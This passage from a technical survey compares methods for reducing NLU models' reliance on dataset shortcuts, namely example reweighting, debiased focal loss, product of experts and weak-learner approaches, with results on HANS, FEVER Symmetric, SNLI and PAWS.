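| $1-b$ | 0.10 | 0.95 | 49% | 34 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9% | 12 |

Only the importance weights remove the correlation between the word and the contradiction label. Weighting by $1-b$ leaves a much weaker correlation in the same direction. With $\gamma=2$ the correlation reverses, so a model that fitted the weighted data would be less likely to predict contradiction when the word is present.

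The case of two labels shows why. If a share $p$ of the examples has the label that the shortcut suggests, their total weight is $p(1-p)^{\gamma}$, and that of the others is $(1-p)p^{\gamma}$. The odds of the suggested label therefore change from $p/(1-p)$ to

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1-\gamma}.$$

With two labels, the odds are even at $\gamma=1$ for any $p$, so $1-b$ is an exact correction. At $\gamma=2$ the odds are exactly inverted. With three labels neither result is exact, but the pattern is similar.

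The correction also depends on using the probability of the correct label. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, instead divides each example's weight by a power of the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label it belongs to. In the case above, that probability would be 0.90 for all 100 examples, so they would all get the same weight and contradictions would keep their 90% share. The method gives examples containing the word less weight in the dataset as a whole, but the word still predicts contradiction just as well.

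Mathew tested these weights on ELECTRA-Small. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of predictions that matched those of the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence that the weights reduce reliance on the shortcut. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, and its comparison of different weight strengths is a simulation.

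### Product of experts

Despite its title, Mathew's paper uses example weights. A true product of experts, the method that Clark and colleagues favoured over weights, changes the prediction on which the loss is calculated. Write $b_k$ and $p_k$ for the probabilities that the bias-only and main models give to label $k$. The method multiplies them label by label and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

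$$\hat p_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j}$$

Training adjusts only the main model to lower the cross-entropy of $\hat p$, and the main model is then used alone on new data. Because the bias-only model already supplies the shortcut's predictions, the cross-entropy falls less if the main model learns the shortcut too.

The theory behind this uses the assumption from He and colleagues' definition of the problem, that the shortcut $s$ and the rest of the input $r$ are independent given the label. In that case

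$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid s)\,\frac{P(y\mid r)}{P(y)}.$$

The bias-only model estimates the first factor, which leaves the second to the main model. Clark and colleagues ignore $P(y)$, the overall frequency of each label, because the labels are equally common in MNLI. They are not equally common in FEVER, so there the main model also learns to disregard the label imbalance, the same complication that affected Schuster and colleagues' weights.

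He and colleagues call their version residual fitting. A classifier computes a score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. Residual fitting adds the bias-only model's scores to the main model's before this step. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the result is the same $\hat p$.

Neither method sets a weight explicitly, but both change how much each example affects the main model. In ordinary training, an example raises the score of its correct label in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers the score of every other label $k$ in proportion to $p_k$. With the product, $\hat p$ replaces $p$, so the push on the score $z_k$ is

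$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=y]-\hat p_k,$$

where the first term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

In the example with 100 sentences, if the main model uses only the negation word and gives each label a probability of one third, $\hat p$ equals the bias-only model's prediction. Each of the 90 contradictions then raises the score for contradiction by 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. Each of the other ten examples lowers it by 0.90, compared with 0.33. The increases and decreases cancel out, so training does not push the model to favour any label based on the word.

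Importance weighting and the product method lead to the same result. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that under both methods the best possible main model predicts $P(y\mid x)$ divided by the bias-only model's probabilities and rescaled to sum to 1. The product method does this without large weights, because an example's gradient on any one logit can't exceed 1 in size.

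The product also responds to the main model's mistakes. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05 on one of the 90 contradictions, the push toward that label is 0.51, compared with 0.095 under the fixed weight $1-b$. If it already gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the push is only 0.006.

As $b$ approaches 1, $\hat p_y$ also approaches 1 unless the main model gives the correct label zero probability, so every push goes to zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. This requires the bias-only model to be confident as well as correct. If it gives the correct label 0.50 and the other two 0.25 each, a main model that gives all three labels equal probability still gets a push of 0.50. When the bias-only model gives all labels the same probability, $\hat p$ equals $p$ and the example counts as it would in ordinary training.

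### Planted shortcuts

To test the methods under controlled conditions, Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MNLI. In the Indicator version, each hypothesis starts with a token that names the correct label 80% of the time. In the Excluder version, the token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out. The bias-only model's only input is this token. The table gives a recurrent network's accuracy on test data with random tokens.

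| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36% | 68.06% | 63.23% |
| Weight $1-b$ | 75.44% | 70.36% | 69.81% |
| Product of experts | 76.27% | 77.33% | 71.85% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.29% | 77.80% | 75.75% |
| Random tokens in training | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.86% |

Weighting by $1-b$ does nearly as well as the product with Indicator, but recovers only about a fifth of the lost accuracy with Excluder. A calibrated bias-only model gives a probability of 0.485 to each of the two labels that the Excluder token doesn't name, so the 97% of examples with those labels get a weight of 0.515 and the other 3% get 0.97. This raises the named label's share of the total weight from 3% to 5.5%, far below the third that would balance the three labels.

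This result comes from the formula $1-b$, which treats a shortcut that narrows the choice to two labels as a weak one. Clark and colleagues attribute it to a general weakness of reweighting, which needs at least some examples free of the shortcut. Reweighting does need such examples, but 3% of the examples here are counterexamples. Importance weights of 0.69 and 11.1 would balance the labels and leave an effective sample size of 24 for every 100 examples.

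The third version, Dependent, breaks the independence assumption. In 80% of the examples, the first token names the correct label nine times out of ten, and in the rest it is random. A second token at the end of the hypothesis shows which case applies. Only the main model has access to this second token.

When the first token is random, the main model learns to cancel out the bias-only model's misplaced confidence in the label that token names. When the main model is then used without the bias-only model, it gives that label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%.

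Clark and colleagues designed the learned-mixin method to prevent this. It lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

$$\hat p_k \;\propto\; p_k\,b_k^{\,g(x)}$$

The function $g(x)$ is always positive and is learned along with the rest of the main model. When $g(x)$ is 1, the result is the ordinary product, and when it is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. In the Dependent test, $g$ averaged 1.91 when the first token was informative and 0.00 when it was random. The average probability of the named label rose to 34.5%.

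Learned-mixin can fail because the main model can set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. A variant discourages this with a penalty that keeps the bias-only component's predictions far from uniform.

### Word overlap and question answering

On real shortcuts, the ranking of the methods changes with the task. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used the overlap classifier described above. They also tested reading comprehension, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage. *Adversarial SQuAD* adds a distracting sentence that resembles the question, and the bias-only model picks out the sentences that share the most distinctive words with the question. *TriviaQA-CP* withholds all questions about places, or all those about people, from training and uses them as the test. Its bias-only model receives only the kind of name each word belongs to.

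| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, recurrent network | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, places | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 50.58 | 42.54 | 41.23 | 39.69 |
| Weight $1-b$ | 69.19 | 52.85 | 41.55 | 40.14 | 39.96 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 53.69 | 47.17 | 44.42 | 40.58 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.00 | 51.65 | 42.25 | 41.15 | 41.31 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.15 | 53.35 | 51.84 | 47.77 | 44.37 |

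The HANS columns show accuracy, the SQuAD column shows F1, and the last two columns show the percentage of exactly correct answers. Clark and colleagues used the test sets to choose the penalty strength for the last row, so that row's figures are probably too high.

The plain weight raised BERT's accuracy on HANS the most, by 6.8 points, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI only from 84.2% to 83.5%. It beat the product by a small margin, and Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between training runs. They suggest that combining two models may add to this instability.

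On question answering, weighting by $1-b$ brought almost no improvement. The likely reason is the same as for Excluder. In these tasks every word in the passage is a possible start or end of the answer, and the SQuAD bias-only model gives all the words in a sentence the same score. Even if it were certain of the right sentence, each word in a 25-word sentence would get a probability of only 0.04. The example's weight would then be 0.96, close to the weight of 1 for an example the bias-only model got completely wrong.

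Combining the predictions avoids this problem because the product uses the bias-only model's probability for every word, not only the correct one. Using that information added 4.6 points on *Adversarial SQuAD* and 3.2 on the questions about places.

### FEVER and the SNLI hard set

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used both debiased focal loss and product of experts to counter clues contained in a single sentence. Their bias-only models received only the claim in FEVER and only the hypothesis in SNLI. They used BERT as the main model for both datasets and also tested InferSent on SNLI. InferSent is an older recurrent network that encodes the two sentences separately.

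| Test data | Main model | Ordinary | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER development set | BERT | 85.99% | 83.07% | 86.46% |
| FEVER Symmetric | BERT | 56.49% | 64.02% | 66.25% |
| SNLI test set | BERT | 90.53% | 89.57% | 90.11% |
| SNLI hard set | BERT | 80.53% | 83.01% | 82.15% |
| SNLI test set | InferSent | 84.24% | 73.54% | 80.35% |
| SNLI hard set | InferSent | 68.91% | 73.05% | 73.69% |

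The gains on FEVER Symmetric are 7.5 and 9.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the weights that Schuster and colleagues computed from phrases. A claim-only network can respond to combinations of words that a list of phrases misses, which may explain part of the difference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a gain of 5.1 points for the phrase-based weights because they subtract their own baseline of 56.5% from the published result of 61.6%, whereas Schuster and colleagues' BERT baseline was 58.3%.

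InferSent's results may show the reversal that the arithmetic predicts for $\gamma=2$. Its accuracy fell by 10.7 points on the full test set and rose by 4.1 on the hard set, leaving the two almost equal. The hard set contains only items that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so predicting against the shortcut would help there. It gains nothing on FEVER Symmetric, because each claim occurs once with each label. The product did better than the focal loss on that set.

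On HANS, debiased focal loss raised BERT's accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%, averaged over four runs, and the product raised it to 66.3%. Averaged over the three kinds of template, accuracy with focal loss was 90.0% on entailed pairs and 48.5% on the others, compared with 98.4% and 25.4% under ordinary training. The model did not learn to reverse the overlap rule, since it still labeled most entailed pairs correctly. The weights roughly doubled accuracy on pairs where the rule fails, but the model still applied the rule to about half of them.

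The corrections were also specific to the shortcut that the bias-only model used. With a hypothesis-only model, accuracy on HANS was 60.4% for the product and 60.6% for the focal loss, slightly lower than the 61.9% from ordinary training. To correct for both shortcuts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the main model's predictions by those of both bias-only models, or averaged the two bias-only predictions before computing the focal weight. This kept most of the gain on each test. The product, for example, reached 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on MNLI's hard examples, where ordinary training reached 77.6%.

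### Residual fitting on HANS

He and colleagues got a different result using a hypothesis-only model. They also trained BERT on MNLI and report F1 scores for HANS's non-entailed pairs. The table's columns separate templates that rearrange the premise's words, copy an unbroken sequence from it, or copy a complete clause.

| Training | Rearranged words | Unbroken sequence | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
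| Ordinary | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Residual fitting, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Residual fitting, handcrafted features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Removing examples, handcrafted features | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The handcrafted features gave the best results on two of the three kinds of template, as expected, because they measure overlap directly. The model built on them, used alone, labels every pair in HANS as entailed. The large gains from the hypothesis-only model are harder to explain, since it can't detect overlap. Training time may account for some of these gains. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with residual fitting and four without it, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used three passes for every method.

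For the last row, He and colleagues deleted every training example that the handcrafted model got right. This is the extreme case of reweighting, since it amounts to giving those examples a weight of zero. Scores on the entailed pairs fell to between 4.7 and 10.0, although the scores in the row look strong. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 66.7 on the non-entailed pairs and zero on the entailed pairs. Without the examples that supported the overlap rule, BERT had learned almost exactly the opposite of that rule.

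### When every label leaks

He and colleagues also planted a shortcut in SNLI to test how widespread a shortcut the method can handle. They started each hypothesis with the name of a label followed by "and". The label was correct in a chosen share of the training examples and random in the rest, and it was random in all the test examples. They used the hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, to imitate a researcher who suspects that the hypothesis contains a shortcut but doesn't know which words create it.

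Ordinary training lost little accuracy until more than 60% of the training examples leaked their labels. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and at 90% it was about 20% lower than with no leak. With residual fitting, the largest drop was about 5%. Without a leak, however, residual fitting was less accurate than ordinary training, because the hypothesis-only model also predicts some labels from legitimate information, and the main model learns less from those examples.

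An ideal bias-only model would be certain of the label on every leaked example and give all labels equal probability on the others. Residual fitting with such a model would be equivalent to deleting the leaked examples. In the experiments, deleting them consistently gave better results than ordinary training, but accuracy still fell when the leak was widespread because few examples remained.

If every training example leaks its label, the bias-only model predicts all of them perfectly and the gradient is zero everywhere, so the main model learns nothing and can only guess. Ordinary training does no better on the test, because nothing in the training data favors the meaning of the sentences over the added word. He and colleagues conclude that such a dataset needs new or altered examples. Importance weights have the same limit, for example with the phrase "nobody is" in SNLI.

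### When the bias-only model is overconfident

All of these corrections depend on the accuracy of $b$. Suppose the bias-only model in the example with 100 sentences overconfidently gives contradiction a probability of 0.97 when the true figure is 0.90. Importance weights would then leave contradictions with 12% of the weight instead of 33%. The weight $1-b$ would leave them with 22%, and debiased focal loss with less than 1%.

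Xiong and colleagues proved that with two labels, once the error in these probabilities passes a certain threshold, a larger error makes the main model less accurate. They then measured this error in bias-only models like those above, as the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. It was 9.8 percentage points for the overlap classifier, 7.1 for the claim-only model and 3.0 for the hypothesis-only model on MNLI. The overlap classifier was overconfident, and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident.

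They reduced these gaps by fitting a small correction to each model's output, then trained BERT five times with each method. The table gives average accuracy before and after the correction.

| Training | HANS | MNLI hard | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 76.8% | 56.5% |
| Weight $1/b$ | 68.4% → 69.4% | 78.4% → 78.9% | 60.8% → 63.8% |
| Product of experts | 68.1% → 70.7% | 79.4% → 79.4% | 62.0% → 65.9% |
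| Residual fitting | 66.5% → 69.8% | 79.5% → 79.6% | 62.3% → 65.7% |

Correcting the bias-only models' probabilities helped on HANS and FEVER, where the errors had been large, but made little difference on MNLI's hard examples. The correction also made these models more accurate, which may explain part of the improvement. A simpler correction that changed only their confidence gave smaller gains, such as 1.3 points instead of 3.9 for the product on FEVER Symmetric.

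The repeated runs also help in interpreting the earlier comparisons. The product and residual fitting are mathematically the same method, so the 1.6-point difference between their uncorrected results on HANS gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Clark and colleagues' plain weight beat the product there by 1.3 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a clearer advantage for weights on HANS, but Xiong and colleagues found practically none with $1/b$. On the other two tests, the product did slightly better than weights.

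Newer methods have not clearly improved on these results with BERT. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) hides the words that most influence a prediction and penalizes the model if its answer changes. This gave 68.6% on HANS, slightly below the 69.2% that Clark and colleagues reported for $1-b$ in 2019, although accuracy on MNLI did not fall. Newer models also learn shortcuts. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) found overlap shortcuts in fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters and treated them after training by discarding part of the change that fine-tuning had made.

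Li and colleagues attribute the limited gains of earlier methods to the bias-only model, which covers only known shortcuts, so the main model can use others. Their method still trains a bias-only model to decide how often to hide words in each example, but it identifies those words by their influence on a trained model's predictions, without anyone listing them in advance.

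## Reweighting without naming the shortcut

Most of the methods above require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, argue that this requirement rules out many tasks. Before building a bias-only model, someone has to study the dataset closely to find its shortcuts, and new datasets appear all the time. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, add that the search may require private details of how the annotators worked.

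Both groups therefore use a classifier to search for shortcuts. It receives the full input, like the main model, but is too limited to learn the task well, so they expect it to learn mostly shortcuts. They then use its probability for the correct label as $b$.

### A model that has seen little data

Utama and colleagues first tested whether BERT learns shortcuts before it learns the task. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. In one version, the digit stood for the correct label in 90% of those examples and for a wrong one in the rest. Early in training, BERT's accuracy was 100% on test items with the correct digit and almost 0% on items with a wrong one. By the end of training, the figures were 97.1% and 61.7%. BERT had learned the digit first and later learned to partly disregard it. But a digit that stands for the label is about as easy as a shortcut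 can be, so the experiment doesn't show that BERT learns subtler ones equally early.

BERT stopped early is too unsure of its predictions to give a useful $b$. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess, so all examples would get similar weights. Utama and colleagues instead trained a copy of BERT on 2,000 random MNLI examples for three passes, which made it overconfident. They chose the sample size and number of passes so that the copy labeled 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples correctly and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. For FEVER, 500 examples and five passes were enough.

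The main model then trains on the full dataset, either by weighting each example by $1-b$ or by using a product of experts. A third option, confidence regularization, trains the main model to imitate an ordinary model whose predictions are made less confident on examples where $b$ is high.

If the small-sample model is overconfident, the weight $1-b$ gives most of the data almost no influence on training. Suppose the model is right on 65 of 100 examples, where it gives the correct label a probability of $b=0.95$, and wrong on the other 35, where $b=0.025$. Those 35 examples then have 91% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 42.

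To recover some of the lost data, Utama and colleagues weaken the small-sample model's predictions during training. At step $t$ they replace its probability $b_k$ for each label $k$ with

$$\frac{b_k^{\,a_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,a_t}},$$

where $a_t$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. At 0.8, a $b$ of 0.95 becomes 0.90, which doubles the example's weight from 0.05 to 0.10. When they let $a_t$ fall to 0, which restores equal weights by the end of training, the main model did no better on a challenge set than an ordinary one. Late exposure to the easy examples was enough for it to pick up the shortcut.

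### A model with few parameters

Sanh and colleagues limit the weak learner's size instead of its training data. They use TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. Trained on all of MNLI, it reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, it correctly labelled 99.8% of the entailed pairs but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs, so it almost always applied the overlap rule.

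Sanh and colleagues also read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. TinyBERT predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. One such hypothesis was "Jon didn't say anything", which follows from a premise about Jon standing in silence. TinyBERT predicted entailment for another 51%, and most of those hypotheses shared at least five words with their premises. It had learned both standard shortcuts, negation and word overlap, without anyone specifying them. It also seemed to associate words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction, a pattern the researchers had not been looking for.

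The main model then trains in a product of experts with the frozen TinyBERT. In a milder version, Sanh and colleagues add 0.3 times the ordinary cross-entropy to the product's loss, so the main model still learns something from examples TinyBERT predicts well.

### One weak model for each label

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a weak model with several labels is a poor detector of shortcuts. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so ruling out two labels makes it confident in the third. A neutral pair with neither shortcut (no negation and little overlap) could get a high $b$ this way.

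Their solution is to train a separate binary classifier, or bias expert, for each label. The expert for contradiction only decides whether a pair is a contradiction. Write $D_i$ for the examples with label $i$, $\bar D_i$ for all others, $p_i(x)$ for the expert's probability that $x$ has label $i$, and $q$ for an ordinary weak model's confidence in the example's correct label. The expert's loss is

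$$-\frac{\lambda_1}{|D_i|}\sum_{D_i} q^{\alpha}\log p_i(x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar D_i|}\sum_{\bar D_i}(1-q)^{\alpha}\log\bigl(1-p_i(x)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ correct for the unequal sizes of the two groups. The weights $q^\alpha$ emphasize contradictions that are easy to guess. The weights $(1-q)^\alpha$ play down easy examples of the other labels, so that the expert doesn't learn the clues to entailment as well. A softmax combines the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities for the product.

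Both changes helped on HANS. Accuracy was 67.9% with neither, 68.5% with the weights alone, 70.0% with binary classifiers alone and 72.6% with both.

### Using the main model's own errors

Other methods do not use a deliberately weak model. Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts with an ordinary one. According to *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022), the method trains this model for a few passes, then trains a second one with larger weights on the examples the first got wrong.

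Ordinary focal loss needs only one model, because it computes each example's weight from that model's current prediction. Rajič and colleagues tested it on MNLI with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% with cross-entropy to 59.5% at $\gamma=5$, while its accuracy on MNLI's hard examples fell from 76.1% to 74.4%.

With focal loss at $\gamma=10$, BERT mostly predicted non-entailment for HANS pairs that rearrange the premise's words, the reverse of its behaviour under cross-entropy. It labelled 15% of the entailed pairs and 91% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, compared with 99% and 7% under cross-entropy. Rajič and colleagues concluded that focal loss alone is a poor remedy and that methods with an auxiliary model are preferable.

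Orgad and Belinkov (2022) replace the weak model in *BLIND* with a success detector, a small classifier that takes the main model's internal representation of an example and predicts whether the main model will label it correctly. The detector is not given the task's labels directly. They reason that if it can still predict success or failure, the main model is probably using some simple feature. The example's weight is $(1-c)^\gamma$, where $c$ is the probability that the detector gives to the actual outcome. Unlike focal loss, this also reduces the weight of predictable mistakes.

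BLIND was tested on social biases, where the shortcut is an association between a label and the writer's dialect or the subject's gender. One task was classifying the sentiment of tweets in African American and mainstream US English. The measure was the gap between the two groups in the share of tweets correctly recognised, averaged over the labels. With BERT, BLIND reduced this gap from 0.267 to 0.240, while a version that used dialect labels reduced it to 0.124 and Just Train Twice to 0.194. On a second task, predicting occupations from biographies, neither BLIND nor Just Train Twice reduced the gap between men and women, though BLIND improved other fairness measures.

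The detector seems to add little to focal loss. It correctly predicted 94% of BERT's successes on the tweets but only 22% of its failures, so the method mostly reduced the weight of examples that BERT already got right. Given the detector's overall accuracy of 76%, these figures imply that BERT was right about 75% of the time, so a detector that always predicted success would have been almost as accurate.

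### Weights from gradients

A more recent method compares the directions in which examples push the model's parameters. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, study models that write out reasoning steps before an answer. They expect a shortcut example to differ from others in two ways. Its gradient $g_i$ points in a different direction from $g_V$, the average gradient on a validation set, and most of it comes from the answer tokens, not from the reasoning. The two measures are

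$$A_i=\cos(g_i,\,g_V),\qquad R_i=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{answer}}\lVert\nabla\ell_t\rVert}{\sum_{t\in\text{answer and reasoning}}\lVert\nabla\ell_t\rVert},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. The ShortcutScore and the example weight are

$$S_i=c_1\max(0,\,\tau_A-A_i)+c_2\max(0,\,R_i-\tau_R),\qquad w_i=e^{-\lambda S_i}.$$

In the experiments, $c_1=c_2=1$, $\tau_A=0.3$, $\tau_R=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$. An example with $A=-0.2$ and $R=0.8$ would have a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.09. One with $A=0.4$ and $R=0.4$ would keep a weight of 1. The full method also changes the gradients of suspect examples, removing the component along $g_V$ and halving the part that comes from answer tokens.

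Cao and colleagues tested it on three synthetic tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In one task, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. The training data follow the shortcut rule in 70% of cases and the true rule in 30%. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
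|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Focal loss | 68.2% | 18.2% |
| ShortcutScore weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Weights and changed gradients | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The improvement is large, but the experiment provides little evidence about language models in practical use. The model has 3.2 million parameters, fewer than TinyBERT. The 500 validation examples for each task all follow the true rule, so the method starts with data from which someone has already removed the shortcut. Cao and colleagues did not test whether simply training on those 500 examples would work as well. They also report 87.6% and 74.2% in their search over settings, using the same settings as the table's last row, and don't explain why these results differ from the ones in that row.

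### Known and unknown shortcuts on HANS

On HANS, methods that don't name the shortcut improve accuracy about as much as those that do. The table compares each result with ordinary training in the same paper because baselines differ between papers.

| Source of the weights | Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | $1-b$ | 62.4% → 69.2% | 84.2% → 83.5% |
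| Overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | Product | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.2% → 83.0% |
| Small sample (Utama and colleagues) | $1-b$ | 61.5% → 68.6% | 84.5% → 81.4% |
| Small sample, weakened over time (Utama and colleagues) | $1-b$ | 61.5% → 69.7% | 84.5% → 82.3% |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.5% → 81.4% |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product and cross-entropy | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.5% → 83.3% |
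| Bias experts (Jeon and colleagues) | Product and cross-entropy | 62.4% → 72.6% | 84.5% → 82.7% |
| Main model (Rajič and colleagues) | Focal loss, $\gamma=0.5$ | 64.8% → 65.2% | 84.1% → 84.1% |

With the same weight, $1-b$, accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.7 points when $b$ came from overlap features and by 3.1 points when it came from the small-sample model.

Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested it on four other NLI datasets. Correcting only for overlap raised accuracy on two of them and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. Using the small-sample model instead raised accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. This supports their argument that correcting one named shortcut can leave others untouched or make them worse, though the differences are small.

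### Two sets of scores on FEVER Symmetric

Scores on FEVER Symmetric are harder to compare because papers report different results for the same method. Schuster and colleagues reported 61.6% for their phrase-based weights, while Utama and colleagues reported 66.5% and Sanh and colleagues reported 57.5%. The reported accuracy of ordinary BERT also varies, from 55.1% to 63.1%.

The gap between 61.6% and 66.5% probably comes from two editions of the test set. Jeon and colleagues list the 66.5% result with 84.6% accuracy on FEVER's development set, the same development accuracy that Schuster and colleagues published with their 61.6%. The gains over ordinary training are also nearly the same, at 3.3 and 3.4 points. Neither Utama and colleagues nor Sanh and colleagues state which edition they used, and the 57.5% matches neither figure.

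The papers fall into two groups, judging by their baselines. With ordinary training, BERT scored between 55.1% and 58.3% in the papers by Schuster, Karimi Mahabadi, Xiong, Sanh and their colleagues, and 63.1% in those by Utama and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues.

| Source of the weights | Training | Ordinary → corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim phrases (Schuster and colleagues) | Balanced weights | 58.3% → 61.6% | 3.3 |
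| Claim-only model (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | Debiased focal loss | 56.5% → 64.0% | 7.5 |
| Claim-only model (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | Product | 56.5% → 66.3% | 9.8 |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product | 55.1% → 60.0% | 4.8 |
| Small sample (Utama and colleagues) | $1-b$ | 63.1% → 65.6% | 2.5 |
| Small sample (Utama and colleagues) | Product | 63.1% → 65.3% | 2.2 |
| Bias experts (Jeon and colleagues) | Product and cross-entropy | 63.1% → 68.1% | 5.0 |

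Utama and colleagues conclude that their method improves challenge-set results as much as naming the shortcut does. On FEVER, that conclusion depends on a mismatched comparison. They took the product-of-experts score of 66.2% from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and subtracted their own baseline of 63.1%, for a gain of 3.1 points. Measured against Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' own baseline, the gain was 9.8 points.

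The fairest comparison is between the two products with similar baselines. The claim-only model gained about twice as much as TinyBERT, although the TinyBERT result varied by more than three points between runs. Knowing that the shortcut was in the claim seems to have helped here.

### Paraphrases with scrambled words

*PAWS* is a challenge set for word overlap in paraphrase detection. Many of its pairs contain the same words in a different order, so their meanings differ. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on Quora's question pairs and reported F1 scores for each label.

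| Training | *PAWS*, duplicates | *PAWS*, non-duplicates | Quora, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.7 | 17.6 | 87.9 |
| Product, overlap features | 50.3 | 61.2 | 84.3 |
| Product, small sample | 44.1 | 69.4 | 77.4 |

The small-sample model gave the larger gain on non-duplicates but made the main model worse at recognising duplicates. The F1 scores imply overall accuracies of roughly 37%, 56% and 60% for the three rows. They also imply that the model in the last row recognised only about half as many duplicates as the ordinary one, so part of its gain comes from labelling fewer pairs as duplicates.

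Jeon and colleagues report accuracy on *PAWS* instead of F1, so their results don't belong in the same table. Bias experts raised accuracy from 33.5% to 58.1%. If the ordinary model recognises nearly every duplicate, as it would by following the overlap rule, Utama and colleagues' scores imply that about 30% of the pairs are duplicates. Always answering "non-duplicate" would then be right about 70% of the time, more often than any of these models.

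### Examples that are easy for good reasons

Instead of relying on knowledge of the shortcut, these methods assume that when a weak model gets an example right, it does so because of a shortcut. Utama and colleagues' own measurements show that this is only partly true. They trained ten small-sample models and tested each on MNLI pairs that a simple overlap classifier got right and on pairs that it got wrong. Nine of the ten scored 79% to 85% on the first group and 56% to 59% on the second. The models clearly relied on overlap, but they were still right on more than half of the pairs where overlap misleads. On pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, their accuracy was 48% to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

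The models may have used a different shortcut on those pairs, or they may have learned some of the task. Either way, they give many of the pairs a high $b$, so the main model learns less from some of the counterexamples that could correct the overlap rule. A bias-only model restricted to overlap features gives the same pairs a low $b$.

Sanh and colleagues' results also suggest that the weak learner takes useful information away from the main model. They trained BERT on SNLI in a product with TinyBERT, and accuracy on SNLI's hard set fell from 81.2% to 78.1%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product with a hypothesis-only model had raised that accuracy by 1.6 points. In question answering, the product with TinyBERT lowered F1 on the original SQuAD test from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised it on Adversarial SQuAD only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding cross-entropy raised the two scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh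 and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT learns more of the real task in question answering, so removing everything it has learned is a mistake.

A stronger weak learner makes the problem worse. When Sanh and colleagues used their largest weak learner, with 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, below chance. The weak learner predicted most of the training examples correctly and confidently, so the main model learned mainly from the examples the weak learner got wrong.

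### What researchers still have to choose

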